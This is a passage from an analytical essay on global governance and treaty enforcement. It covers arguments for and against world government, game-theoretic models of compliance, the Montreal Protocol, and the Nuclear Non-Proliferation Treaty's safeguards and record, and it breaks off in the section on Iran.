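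Caplan's 5 percent is admittedly guesswork, and it doesn't isolate how much a world government would add to the danger. A guess on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy puts the chance of global totalitarianism in the next century or two at "far less than 50%", even after a world government was established. This range is too wide to settle much. Jebari and Adler cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of human extinction or irreversible collapse this century. If a world government halved that risk, it would fall by about 8 percentage points. Assuming that permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction, world government would then be justified only if it added less than 8 points to the chance of such tyranny. Nobody has good evidence on whether it would add more or less than that. Hughes (2008), in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, is right that anarchy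 has risks as well as government, but this doesn't establish which risks are larger.

Even a mild world government would leave people fewer ways to escape bad policies. The law professor Ilya Somin (2017), in *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*, supports globalisation but opposes world government. In the Cato Institute version of the essay, he argues that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" by moving elsewhere, and that voters, who already know too little about what national governments do, would have even more trouble keeping track of a global one.

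A related objection, which Harari shares, is that the world has no shared public. One World Trust replies that he has the order backwards, because common dangers create the sense of a shared fate. It cites Greta Thunberg's school climate strikes as an example. But a common danger can also set people against each other. Jebari and Adler recall that during the Covid-19 pandemic, governments hoarded protective equipment, closed borders counterproductively and in some cases spread disinformation about foreign vaccines.

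### Is a world state coming anyway?

Many people would say that a world government is impossible. As Jebari and Adler summarise him, the political scientist John Mearsheimer argues that states with no authority above them must seek power to survive, and that strong states use international institutions as tools. On this view, states that value their sovereignty won't submit to such institutions peacefully, and the oceans make it too hard for one state to conquer the rest. Jebari and Adler reply that nuclear-powered fleets, satellites, long-range drones and cyber warfare all help a state use force far from home. They don't discuss in any detail whether states would submit peacefully. Their reply therefore makes a world empire seem more feasible, but does little to show that states would willingly join a world government.

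Alexander Wendt, another political scientist, argued in 2003 that a world state is inevitable and guessed that it would arrive within about 200 years. He starts from the claim that people and groups want recognition as equals, sometimes enough to risk their safety. A group that others treat as inferior keeps struggling, and holding it down takes a lot of resources, so unequal arrangements eventually break down. States that recognise each other fight more limited wars and cooperate against aggressors. But any state can still withdraw its recognition, and Wendt argues that only a world state could make recognition a right that nobody can take away.

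Wendt may well be right that unequal orders are unstable. His claim that the struggle for recognition ends in a single world state is less clear, since national movements have often sought recognition by demanding their own state.

Jebari and Adler more cautiously predict a "world system of governance", which would greatly reduce the risk of war, settle disputes with an authority that states see as legitimate, and make cooperation much easier. They draw on several theories of international relations and note that world trade grew from about 25 percent of global output in 1972 to about 63 percent in 2022. But growth in trade is weak evidence that a lasting political order will follow. Some of the theories also depend on liberal democracy continuing to spread, which looked more likely in the 1990s than it does now.

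The federalists' term also covers a voluntary union of sovereign states, such as the European Union. If the world came to resemble such a union, Harari and the federalists could both claim to have been right.

If Ord's estimate of one in six per century were correct and stayed constant, humanity would have about a 31 percent chance of extinction or irreversible collapse during the 200 years that Wendt allows for a world state to form. A world state might still make later centuries safer, but somebody would have to manage the risks of nuclear weapons, pathogens and AI in the meantime.

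### Would a federation be safer?

Federalists reply that most of these objections apply to a world state that replaces nations, which few people want. One World Trust would instead add a layer above nations that follows *subsidiarity*, leaving every decision to the lowest level that can handle it well. Democracy Without Borders, a group that campaigns for global democracy, has the same aim. The post compares today's 193 states with the young United States, arguing that the country worked better under a federal government than as a loose confederation before 1789.

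It also has a good answer to Harari's claim that pursuing national interests doesn't conflict with cooperation. It compares this to telling someone in a prisoner's dilemma that self-interest doesn't conflict with cooperating with the other prisoner. Whether they conflict depends on how the game is set up, and federalists want to change that setup.

A federation would avoid some of the objections. National governments would stay close to their citizens, which would answer much of Kant's worry about distance. Countries could still try different taxes, schools and health systems and copy whatever worked. People who disliked one country's laws could move to another, although moving wouldn't help them escape a bad global law on AI.

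Caplan's objection is harder to answer. A federation that could stop the United States or China from building a forbidden weapon would need more force than either of them, or would have to disarm them first. It could then use that force to take over powers it was supposed to leave to its members. No outside country would remain to resist it, and members might not be able to leave. The American comparison isn't reassuring here, since the federal government went to war in 1861 to keep the southern states from leaving.

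The political scientist Daniel Deudney has proposed a global institution meant to avoid this. As Jebari and Adler describe it, the world's weapons would not be under a single command, and control systems would require several separate authorities to agree, so that none could seize power alone. This reduces the danger of tyranny, but it also lets any one authority block action against a violator. Baruch wanted to abolish the veto to prevent such blocking.

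A federation would have fewer tasks, but the lack of a shared public would still be a problem. Those tasks would include war and weapons, on which an outvoted minority may find it hardest to accept the result. Countries would also disagree about how to allocate votes. If votes were allocated by population, China would have about 17 percent and the United States about 4 percent, which the US government would be very unlikely to accept.

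A world federation would be almost as hard to create as a unitary world state, because the powers it would need first are the ones governments guard most closely. The Baruch Plan would have given an international authority power over a single technology, at a time when only one country had the bomb, and it still failed. Infeasibility is probably the decisive objection for at least the next few decades.

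Harari's case against a single global government is therefore well supported if he means a unitary state. His better arguments against a federation are that states won't agree to one soon and that a mistake might be impossible to undo. Neither argument solves the problem of Bostrom's pathogen, because one country outside the rules could be enough for a disaster. Bostrom suggests starting with more modest measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers. National governments could adopt these now, although he warns that they would cover only some of the possible dangers, and perhaps only for a time.

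## How can rules hold when nobody stands above states?

States trade with each other, deliver each other's mail and limit some of their weapons under rules that no higher authority enforces. Political scientists call this "governance without government", which is also the title of a 1992 collection edited by James Rosenau and Ernst-Otto Czempiel. In the best-known explanation, *After Hegemony* (1984), Robert Keohane argued that self-interested states create international institutions because these make it easier to reach agreements and to find out what other states are doing. Xinyuan Dai writes in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* (2002) that one simple model, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, has largely shaped this work since the mid-1980s.

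### Repeating the game

Suppose countries A and B play the original prisoner's dilemma every year, with no fixed last year. Each holds back until it finds the other racing, then races for good. Each year, a country gets T (5) if it cheats while the other holds back, R (3) if both hold back and P (1) if both race. A country values next year's payoffs at d times this year's, so if d is 0.8, a payoff of 1 next year is worth 0.8 now. Cheating goes undetected for k years.

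A country that always holds back gets R every year, which is worth R / (1 − d) in total. A cheat gets T for k years and P from then on, which is worth [T(1 − dᵏ) + P dᵏ] / (1 − d). Restraint is at least as good as cheating when

dᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the right-hand side is 0.5, so d must be at least 0.50 if the rival notices cheating after one year and at least 0.84 if it takes four. For a country with a d of 0.8, restraint is worth 15, while cheating is worth 9 if the rival notices after one year and 16.8 if it takes four. This country would therefore keep the agreement if inspections were good and break it if they were poor.

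| Lowest d at which restraint holds | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Cheating yields 11 instead of 5 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Cheating yields 5, but a detected cheat also loses trade worth 3 a year | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.88 |

*Verification*, or checking that other parties keep an agreement, reduces k. Countries can verify with satellites, spies and inspections of nuclear plants or chemical factories. The value of d depends on how likely the agreement is to last as well as on patience, so a government that sees a one in ten chance each year that the agreement will collapse anyway should reduce its d by a tenth. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee restraint, because two countries that each expect the other to race will still race, however patient they are.

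The formula also assumes that the injured country can still respond once it finds out. If secret racing gives A a weapon so powerful that B can never catch up, mutual racing never follows. A then gets 5 every year instead of 3, so no amount of patience makes restraint worthwhile. B gets 0 every year, so it won't hold back if it sees this coming. A violation that kills everyone also leaves nobody to retaliate, so the threat of retaliation can't deter it. A cautious government would avoid such a violation anyway, but a group that wants the catastrophe would not.

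Rules on technologies this dangerous therefore have to catch violators while they are still preparing. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) shows that an agreement would be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, if inspectors were certain to notice as soon as a country began to arm and inspection revealed nothing else of military value. The cheating country would gain no head start, because its rival would react just as it would have done without an agreement. The rival might still lose the race that followed, but it would be no worse off for having signed, and until then both countries would save the cost of arming.

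### What takes the place of police

The simplest punishment is *reciprocity*, in which each state keeps its side of the bargain only while the others do. It works well in trade. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* contrasts the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members exchange concessions and can bring claims against one another, with human rights treaties, which involve no such exchange. If one government tortures its citizens, that gives other governments no reason to torture theirs. Reciprocity is also crude when a weapons treaty has many members. If one of ten countries builds a forbidden weapon and the other nine respond by building it too, they threaten one another as well as the violator. It would also make no sense to respond to an illegal pathogen by making another one.

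A state that cheats may also damage its *reputation*, leading other governments to refuse deals with it on unrelated matters. This risk gives states a reason to keep even minor rules, but only if others would learn of a violation and care about it. It seems unlikely to stop a government that expects cheating to bring a decisive advantage, since others may have to deal with that government whether they trust it or not.

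Outcasting is a stronger punishment. It means "denying the disobedient the benefits of social cooperation and membership". In *Outcasting*, Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) use it to answer the old objection that international law isn't really law because no police force or army enforces it. They argue that law has often done without police, as in medieval Iceland and the canon law of the Church. Usually the international body only sets the rules, and member states shut the violator out. In their own summary, Opinio Juris' *Outcasting* (2011), they insist that this is much more than shaming, and give the WTO as an example.

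Hathaway and Shapiro think that treaties can adapt outcasting to different problems. If excluding a violator also hurts the states that do it, the treaty can make exclusion compulsory. If states might be too eager to exclude others, a tribunal can rule first or limit the penalty. If the treaty provides a public good that members can't deny to a violator, such as safety from a pandemic or a nuclear winter, they can withhold something else.

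The bottom row of the table shows how much outcasting could help. When detection takes four years, a trade penalty of 3 a year lowers the required d from 0.84 to 0.73. Hathaway and Shapiro acknowledge that outcasting depends on the target having benefits to lose, favours powerful states over weak ones and can't use force. A state that already trades little has little to lose from exclusion, while excluding a very large economy can hurt everyone else.

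Some violations don't call for punishment. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that states tend to keep their treaties. Officials don't have time to recalculate the costs and benefits of every rule, so they follow the existing ones. Governments also help write the treaties they sign, and often work out what their interests are in the process. When they do break the rules, the usual causes are vague wording, a lack of money or expertise, or social and economic changes beyond their control. The remedy is then to settle disputes, publish information and help poorer states comply. Chayes and Chayes regard sanctions as expensive, hard to organise and of doubtful use.

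They admit that nobody can prove a general tendency to comply. They ask how one would weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They also note that compliance may achieve little: members of the whaling convention fully obeyed its quotas, but the quotas were too high and the whale population crashed. Help with compliance seems most useful in coordination games and stag hunts, where states want the agreement to work, but it does little to stop a government that wants the forbidden weapon and can afford it.

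The last mechanism is *national law*. Companies, laboratories and citizens, unlike states, have a government above them, so a treaty can require each government to pass a law that ordinary courts and police then enforce. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that the Biological Weapons Convention and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which concerns the spread of weapons to non-state groups, already provide a legal basis for making companies that sell made-to-order DNA screen their orders. States would only have to clarify that the duty exists, although the article says consensus on this would probably be difficult. It also warns that an unregulated supplier anywhere could become a safe haven. National law works well against private recklessness but does little to stop a government from running its own secret laboratory.

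### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer combines most of these mechanisms. Governments adopted it in 1987 to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. At first, industrial countries only had to halve their use by the end of the century. Later amendments required industrial countries to stop producing CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, with small exemptions.

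The ozone layer protects every country, including those outside the Montreal Protocol, so members put pressure on outsiders by restricting trade. From 1990 members could not import CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later they could not export CFCs to them. A country that stayed out saved the cost of switching to other chemicals but lost more of its market each time another country joined. The treaty also made joining cheaper for developing countries. It gave them about ten extra years to meet the main deadlines, and a Multilateral Fund, to which richer countries contribute, has paid many of their extra costs since 1991. National governments enforced the limits against their own firms.

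Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30*, otherwise pessimistic about environmental treaties, credits the Montreal Protocol with phasing out 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances. Cheating has been fairly easy to detect because CFCs escape into air that anyone can sample. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there cracked down. The delay of roughly six years did limited damage to the ozone layer, but a similar delay in finding a secret weapons programme could be fatal.

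Some scholars think the Montreal Protocol achieved less than it seems. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) say that most of the emissions cuts came before countries ratified it. They quote Scott Barrett's view that the treaty may not have done much more good than countries would have done acting separately, and a study by James Murdoch and Todd Sandler that found polluters willing to make the cuts voluntarily. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* reports that some researchers call ozone a "benign" problem for the European Community, meaning that its members wanted much the same thing.

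These doubts apply more to the early cuts than to the whole record. Downs and colleagues were writing in 1996, fourteen years before developing countries had to give up CFCs, and it is harder to believe that they would all have done so as quickly without the trade limits and the fund. But the critics are right that the temptation to cheat was small. Losing trade was a serious threat because a government that cheated stood to gain little more than cheap refrigerators.

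### Do states only make easy promises?

Downs and colleagues argue more generally that states will comply without much enforcement if they mostly choose to sign treaties that require little of them. Their good record is then almost no evidence of whether they would keep a demanding treaty. Downs and colleagues compare this to a school board member who wants to cut music budgets. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras make about equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her orchestras may have switched from Mahler to easier pieces by Haydn.

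The paper measures a treaty's *depth* by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. In its model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and can agree to lower them. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits, so enforcing them takes longer punishments. With a discount factor of 0.95, two periods of punishment can enforce a 5 percent cut, but even permanent punishment can't enforce a cut of more than about 37 percent.

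American arms agreements since 1945 partly fit this pattern. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union froze land-based missile launchers at about their existing number. SALT II reduced launchers but left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. In trade, deeper agreements came with stronger enforcement. Under the old trade agreement, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members authorised sanctions only once. When the WTO replaced it, rulings took effect unless every member agreed to reject them, which is close to what Baruch had wanted for atomic energy. But in December 2019 the WTO's appeals body stopped working because the United States had blocked new appointments, so a country that lost a case could stall the ruling by appealing.

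The best counterexamples are the arms treaties of the late Cold War and just after it, which made deep cuts and had no penalty clauses. Downs and colleagues largely discount them because the Soviet system was collapsing. This is reasonable for the later treaties but less so for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in 1987, when the Soviet Union was still intact. A treaty without a penalty clause may also carry penalties in practice. Dai credits Downs and colleagues with showing that some US–Soviet agreements held partly because each side expected the other to punish any dramatic violation.

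Between the world wars, that expectation was much weaker. The Washington Naval Treaty allowed aircraft carriers converted from battle cruisers to weigh up to 33,000 tons, yet the American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* weighed nearly 36,000. One Japanese cruiser was 20 percent heavier than Japan had announced. Downs and colleagues cite a historian who concluded that the United States missed most of Japan's violations, and that domestic politics discouraged it from acting on those it noticed. NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that the United States still keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If so, k in the formula should include both the time a government takes to find out and the time it takes to respond, which inspectors cannot shorten.

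### How treaties perform on average

The broadest evidence on whether treaties work comes from *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022). Hoffman told Democracy Without Borders that over ten years his team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties. Only about 82 of these gave enough detail to combine, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, and the team analysed 53 treaties. *Lessons for COP30* wrongly says the team analysed 250,000 agreements, which is roughly the number of treaties in existence.

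The team converted the results to a common scale and compared six policy fields. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, report that only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect overall, and some may have done harm. The evaluations linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to worse human rights practices and more child labour, possibly because repressive governments improved their diplomatic reputation by signing and lost little by breaking their promises.

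Outside trade and finance, enforcement, including financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies, was the only design choice associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. The study's published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, already included comparisons of enforcement mechanisms and policy fields, so the team didn't pick them after seeing the results. The finding is bad news for the rules on catastrophic dangers. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) finds that international law covers nuclear weapons and climate change, but that the institutions often lack clear ways to enforce it.

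The review's findings call for caution because it left out treaties between only two countries, and so most of the US–Soviet arms agreements. Its 53 treaties are also a tiny share of the total, and researchers study the ones whose effects they can measure. If a treaty prevents a nuclear war, that effect is hard to measure because the war never happens. Poirier and Hoffman themselves say that many treaties may lack rigorous studies. States might also accept penalties mainly where they already intend to comply, in which case the penalties explain less of the treaties' success.

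The result on transparency need not contradict the repeated game, where faster detection makes restraint easier. In the game, detection leads to punishment, but in practice punishment is often missing. The pooled figure also mixes arms treaties with human rights and environmental ones, where transparency may mean little more than a government reporting on itself, so it doesn't show that weapons inspections are useless. The review agrees with Downs and colleagues on one point, that enforcement is important where states are tempted to break their promises.

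### When inspectors see too much

Arms races are expensive, but Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals still refuse enough inspection to rule out cheating because it would reveal more than whether they are keeping the agreement. An inspector who checks a military base for banned missiles also learns how to attack it. The inspecting country might then prefer to use that knowledge rather than keep the agreement.

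Inspections under an agreement must be intrusive enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the inspected country becomes unsafe. Suppose deterrence requires a 70 percent chance of catching a violation, but any inspection with more than a 50 percent chance of catching one would expose the country's air defences. Then no level of inspection satisfies both sides, even if neither plans to cheat. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) lists this problem among the technical challenges for any new nuclear agreement.

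In Iraq, Saddam Hussein had suspended his programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but he kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden those programmes also protected him, and his palaces were large enough to conceal serious weapons work. Inspecting the office or the palaces would have shown the United States how to kill or overthrow him, and it was trying to help his opponents do that. Captured recordings of his meetings show that he and his officials discussed this danger. Many American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

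In the 1930s, Britain opposed inspections of its forces because they would have revealed their weakness, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to help defend France against a German attack, and France might have stopped believing the promise if it had known how weak those forces were. France would not accept limits on armies and aircraft without inspections, so the powers did not limit either. They did limit large warships, which took years to build and which spies could easily count. Coe and Vaynman regard the warship treaties as a modest success, although some carriers and cruisers exceeded the agreed weight, which was harder to check than the number of ships.

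The INF Treaty shows that better design can help. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", which the Soviet Union refused. American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in their most sensitive factories either. The negotiators settled for narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. Some cheating remained possible, but both governments thought the risk was low enough to accept.

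Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their three cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races, not how much of the spending this problem caused. Distrust, ambition and domestic politics also contributed, and three cases can't show how often each was decisive. Still, the documents from Iraq and Britain are good evidence that governments sometimes refuse inspection for reasons other than guilt.

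Coe and Vaynman suggest three things that would make agreements easier. The first is an independent inspector, trusted by both sides, who would report only whether a country was complying and keep everything else secret. The UN inspectors in Iraq were supposed to be independent, but the CIA penetrated their teams. The second is better satellites and sensors, which would let countries check on one another without entering. The third is openness, because open societies have fewer secrets for an inspector to find. Much also depends on the technology. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons, because a warship is large and nobody would mistake it for a civilian product.

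## What did the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty achieve, and how?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) comes closer than any other agreement to the rules Harari has in mind. It covers the most destructive weapons that exist, and nearly every state has joined while remaining sovereign. It took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. It is much less ambitious than the Baruch Plan because it only provides for inspections of nuclear plants.

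### The bargain

The NPT has two classes of member. States that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 are *nuclear-weapon states*: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Any other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has since built nuclear weapons. The treaty's articles specify the obligations of each class, a level of detail that Harari's speeches lack.

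| Article | Who is bound | The obligation |
|---|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states | Not to hand over nuclear weapons or control of them, and not to help other states make them |
| II | Non-nuclear-weapon states | Not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons |
| III | Non-nuclear-weapon states, and all exporters | To accept inspection of all their nuclear material, and to export such material and special equipment to non-nuclear states only under inspection |
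| IV | All members | To respect each member's right to peaceful nuclear energy, and to share the technology if they can |
| VI | All members | To negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament |
| X | Any member that wants to leave | To give three months' notice and explain which extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests |

Many governments disliked this arrangement. The Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50* recalls that Argentina described it as "the disarmament of the disarmed". Article VI, the disarmament clause, was meant to address this objection. According to *Is the NPT unraveling?*, it was widely understood at the time that other states were unlikely to renounce the bomb forever while five countries kept theirs. But the commitment to disarm is weaker than the commitment not to acquire the bomb. Inspectors can check whether a country is diverting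 plutonium, while Article VI sets no deadline or target number of warheads and provides for no inspections.

Articles IV and X together leave another gap by letting a member lawfully do most of the work towards a bomb and then give three months' notice of withdrawal. Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. *Enrichment* raises that share, to about 3 to 5 percent for most power reactors and about 90 percent for weapons. The NPT sets no upper limit on enrichment, provided that the purpose is peaceful and inspectors can see the material.

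### How inspectors check

*Safeguards* are the accounting and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, checks that no country diverts nuclear material to weapons. A non-nuclear state starts by declaring all its nuclear material and the design of every plant that handles it. The plants then keep accounts, much as a bank does, and regularly measure what they actually have. The difference between the books and the measurement is the *material unaccounted for*:

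opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg, ships 150 kg and finds 548 kg in its stores at the end of the year. It should have 550 kg, so 2 kg is unaccounted for. Some plutonium may be stuck in the pipes, the scales may be slightly wrong, or somebody may have taken some. IAEA inspectors check the accounts by weighing and sampling material themselves. Between visits they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container.

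To judge how much a gap matters, the IAEA uses the *significant quantity*, roughly the amount from which a country might make one bomb, allowing for losses during production. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20 percent uranium-235). Less can be enough for a bomb, since the one dropped on Nagasaki contained only about 6 kg of plutonium. For material nearly ready for use in a weapon, the IAEA aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity within about a month. In the repeated game, that would make k, the time cheating goes unnoticed, about a twelfth of a year.

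Accounting works less well at very large plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1 percent, the error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so cameras and seals matter more there than accounting does.

A bigger weakness became obvious after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT member, had been running a large secret weapons programme. They had been checking the material Iraq declared, with little power to look for anything else. In 1997 the IAEA therefore adopted the *Additional Protocol*, under which a state also declares its uranium mines, fuel-related research and centrifuge workshops. Inspectors can visit more places, often with a day's notice, and wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium. About 140 states have accepted the protocol, but it is voluntary. Iran signed it in 2003, never ratified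 it and stopped applying it in 2021.

If a state breaks its safeguards agreement, the IAEA's 35-nation board can report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto the sanctions, and they are the same five countries that the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons.

### What suppliers refuse to sell

Governments also try to control what a would-be nuclear power can buy. In 1974 India exploded a device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. Its members agree on lists of sensitive goods, from whole reactors to the special steels and machine tools that centrifuges require, and on the conditions for selling them. Each government licenses its own companies under its own laws, and the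 group has no treaty or police.

These controls work because few countries can make the goods, but they slow a nuclear programme down more than they prevent it. Some people hope advanced chips could play a similar role for AI. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who worked on Pakistan's bomb, ran a network that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea until 2003. Some of the parts came from a factory in Malaysia, which was outside the group.

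The suppliers also weakened their own rule in 2008 when, under strong American pressure, they exempted India, which has never joined the NPT and keeps its military plants closed to inspectors. India had been shut out of nuclear trade for 34 years, a clear case of outcasting, but this had not persuaded it to disarm. The exemption let India keep its nuclear weapons and still get much of the trade that other countries had given up such weapons to get.

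### Nine countries instead of twenty

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the thought that there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI)'s *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) lists nine today, which are India, Pakistan, Israel, North Korea and the five that the treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states. Israel probably had its first weapons before the treaty opened for signature in 1968. Since then, only India, Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa have built their own, and South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining the treaty in 1991.

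This is an impressive record, but Kennedy's forecast is a poor measure of what the treaty achieved. He was describing what might happen if diplomacy failed, and he was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests. Forecasts like his also tended to count the countries that could build a bomb, and there were always far fewer countries that wanted one.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, makes a stronger claim for the treaty in *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, which states that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the NPT and its safeguards. This is slightly less certain because American intelligence suspected in the 1990s that North Korea, then still a member, might already have one or two bombs. Even if the claim is true, it may only mean that the countries that wanted a bomb stayed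 out of the treaty.

Treaty members could pursue the bomb less often than non-members even if the treaty had no effect, because countries that don't want the bomb are more likely to join. Suppose that 10 countries out of 100 want the bomb and the treaty changes no one's behavior. Of the 90 that don't want it, 85 join. Of the 10 that do, 2 join to look innocent. Then 2 of the 87 members pursue a bomb (about 2 percent), compared with 8 of the 13 non-members (about 62 percent).

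In 2016 the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this, as CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains. Of the 13 earlier statistical studies they listed, six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated how likely each country was in each year to have ratified the NPT, given its other characteristics, then matched members with non-members that looked very similar. In the matched sample, the estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for members.

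That is a large difference, though it shouldn't be applied to every member, since many have no means of building a bomb. Matching can still only account for differences that researchers can observe, and a government that secretly wants the bomb has good reason to hide it. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the direction of their result, but smaller ones could still make the treaty look more effective than it was. CSIS calls the study the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that statistics can settle the question.

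The treaty could also plausibly restrain a government that regrets joining. New leaders might want nuclear weapons after their predecessors joined the treaty. To escape inspection, they would have to expel the inspectors publicly, which would alert powerful rivals to their plans while there was still time to stop them. This would be true even if the government had been insincere when it signed.

### Allies, superpowers and countries that never wanted the bomb

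Alliances probably explain a good deal of the restraint. West Germany, Japan and South Korea could all have built nuclear weapons, and all had threatening neighbours, but the United States had promised to defend them. That promise also gave the United States leverage. When South Korea began a secret weapons programme in the 1970s, American officials warned that it could lose their protection, and it ratified the NPT in 1975. The Soviet Union also kept its East European allies from getting the bomb, and gave them even less say in the matter.

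Many other countries had no use for a bomb. It is expensive and alarms the neighbours, and most states have no enemy that would justify one. Argentina and Brazil both had suspicious nuclear programmes, but they ended their rivalry themselves and set up a joint inspectorate in 1991, years before either joined the NPT. For countries like these, the treaty was what Downs and colleagues would call shallow, because it required little beyond what they would have done anyway.

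A more cynical explanation is that the NPT was collusion between the superpowers. In 1967, during the Vietnam War, the American and Soviet delegations in Geneva presented identical drafts of the treaty. Both governments wanted to keep the bomb from other countries, including their own allies, and the Soviets particularly feared a West German bomb. On this reading, the rules on peaceful energy and disarmament were concessions to get everyone else to sign. France and China seem to have seen it similarly, and didn't join until 1992.

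Some of these explanations can be true together. Taiwan belonged to the NPT when the United States forced it to shut down suspicious nuclear work in the 1970s and again in 1988, and inspections had helped to raise the alarm. Kaplow (2015) finds that the pattern of a state's memberships in non-proliferation agreements affects how likely other governments are to make sacrifices to stop it if it seeks the bomb. He argues that they treat those memberships as a sign of whether pressure would work. If he is right, the treaties contribute to some of the apparent effect of great-power pressure.

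The treaty probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, mainly by making secret programmes riskier and giving powerful states a reason to act against them, but how much it contributed is very uncertain. The collusion reading matters for Harari's argument, even though a cartel can limit the spread as well as a fair bargain can. No world government enforced the NPT, but two superpowers did much of what a world government would have done for two decades, so nobody knows how well the same rules would have worked among equally powerful states.

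### The countries outside and the one that left

India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the NPT, so they did not break a promise to its members by building nuclear weapons. Each also had at least one great power that cared more about good relations with it than about getting it to disarm.

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not accept safeguards until 1992. Within months, the inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. It refused to let them see two waste sites, announced in 1993 that it was leaving the treaty, and suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production. The deal collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal again in January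 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. SIPRI estimates that it now has around 60 warheads and enough material for at least 30 more.

The safeguards worked in this case, since inspectors found the discrepancy in 1992, fourteen years before North Korea's first nuclear test. But other governments had no response they were willing to carry through, so punishment in the repeated game came late and was too weak. War could have destroyed Seoul, which is within range of North Korean artillery, and China did not want its neighbour to collapse. North Korea also traded so little that sanctions had limited force.

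### Iran

Iran has belonged to the NPT since 1970, and its case is testing almost every part of the system. The formal dispute concerns uranium traces that inspectors found at several undeclared sites. According to the Hindustan Times' *UN nuclear watchdog board 'reports' Iran to the UN Security Council*, Western officials suspect the traces could be further evidence of a secret weapons programme that ran until 2003. Iran says its nuclear programme is entirely peaceful. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined the attacks.

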